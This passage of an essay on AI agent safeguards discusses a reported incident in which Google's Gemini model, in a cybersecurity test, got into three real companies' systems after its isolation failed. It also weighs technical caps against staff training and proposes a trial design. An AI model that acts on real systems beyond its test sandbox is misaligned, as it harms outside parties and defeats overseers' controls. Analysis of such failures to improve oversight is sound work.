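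According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Its model stopped once it identified the companies as real, but by then the isolation had failed and the model had already got in. A company that counts this as a success has less reason to find out why the isolation failed.

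These companies know as much about AI as anyone, so a general lack of expertise can't explain what happened. They seem not to have clearly agreed who would check the connection. That supports the view that an organisation can defeat its own technical safeguards.

People who favour technical limits can fairly reply that an automatic test of the connection before each run would probably have caught the mistake without relying on anyone to notice it, though someone would have had to require that test. The disclosures describe only failures, so they can't show how often isolation works.

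The oven-maker could make the same mistake when it tests its agent on a copy of the ordering system. The firm and the vendor might each assume that the other had disconnected the copy's email, and forty suppliers would receive orders nobody meant to place. To prevent this, the firm could name one person to try sending an email from the copy before each trial.

### How to test whether software is enough

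The best evidence would come from firms with strict technical limits and badly prepared staff. A vendor with several hundred customers could deliver its purchasing agent with narrow permissions and low spending caps. It could then offer training for directors and overseers to a randomly chosen half of the customers. After a year, independent researchers would compare the two groups' losses, using the firms' accounts rather than a survey.

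The researchers would also have to check whether the limits were still in place. If the untrained firms had left them alone and lost no more than the trained ones, software could replace much of the preparation. If many had raised their caps so high that they no longer stopped anything, firms would still need people who understood what the limits were for. The researchers should also count the good orders that the limits delayed.

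Large losses are rare, so the trial would have to be big. If untrained firms averaged one large loss a year and trained firms had half as many, researchers would need about 50 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If untrained firms averaged only one every ten years and trained firms still had half as many, researchers would need about 470 in each group.

Vendors could provide some evidence sooner if their software records when customers change a cap. Increases that cluster near the end of a quarter would suggest pressure. If the oven-maker's cap hasn't stopped an order for a year, the agent may be reliable or the cap may be too high. The auditor could find out which by planting one oversized order.
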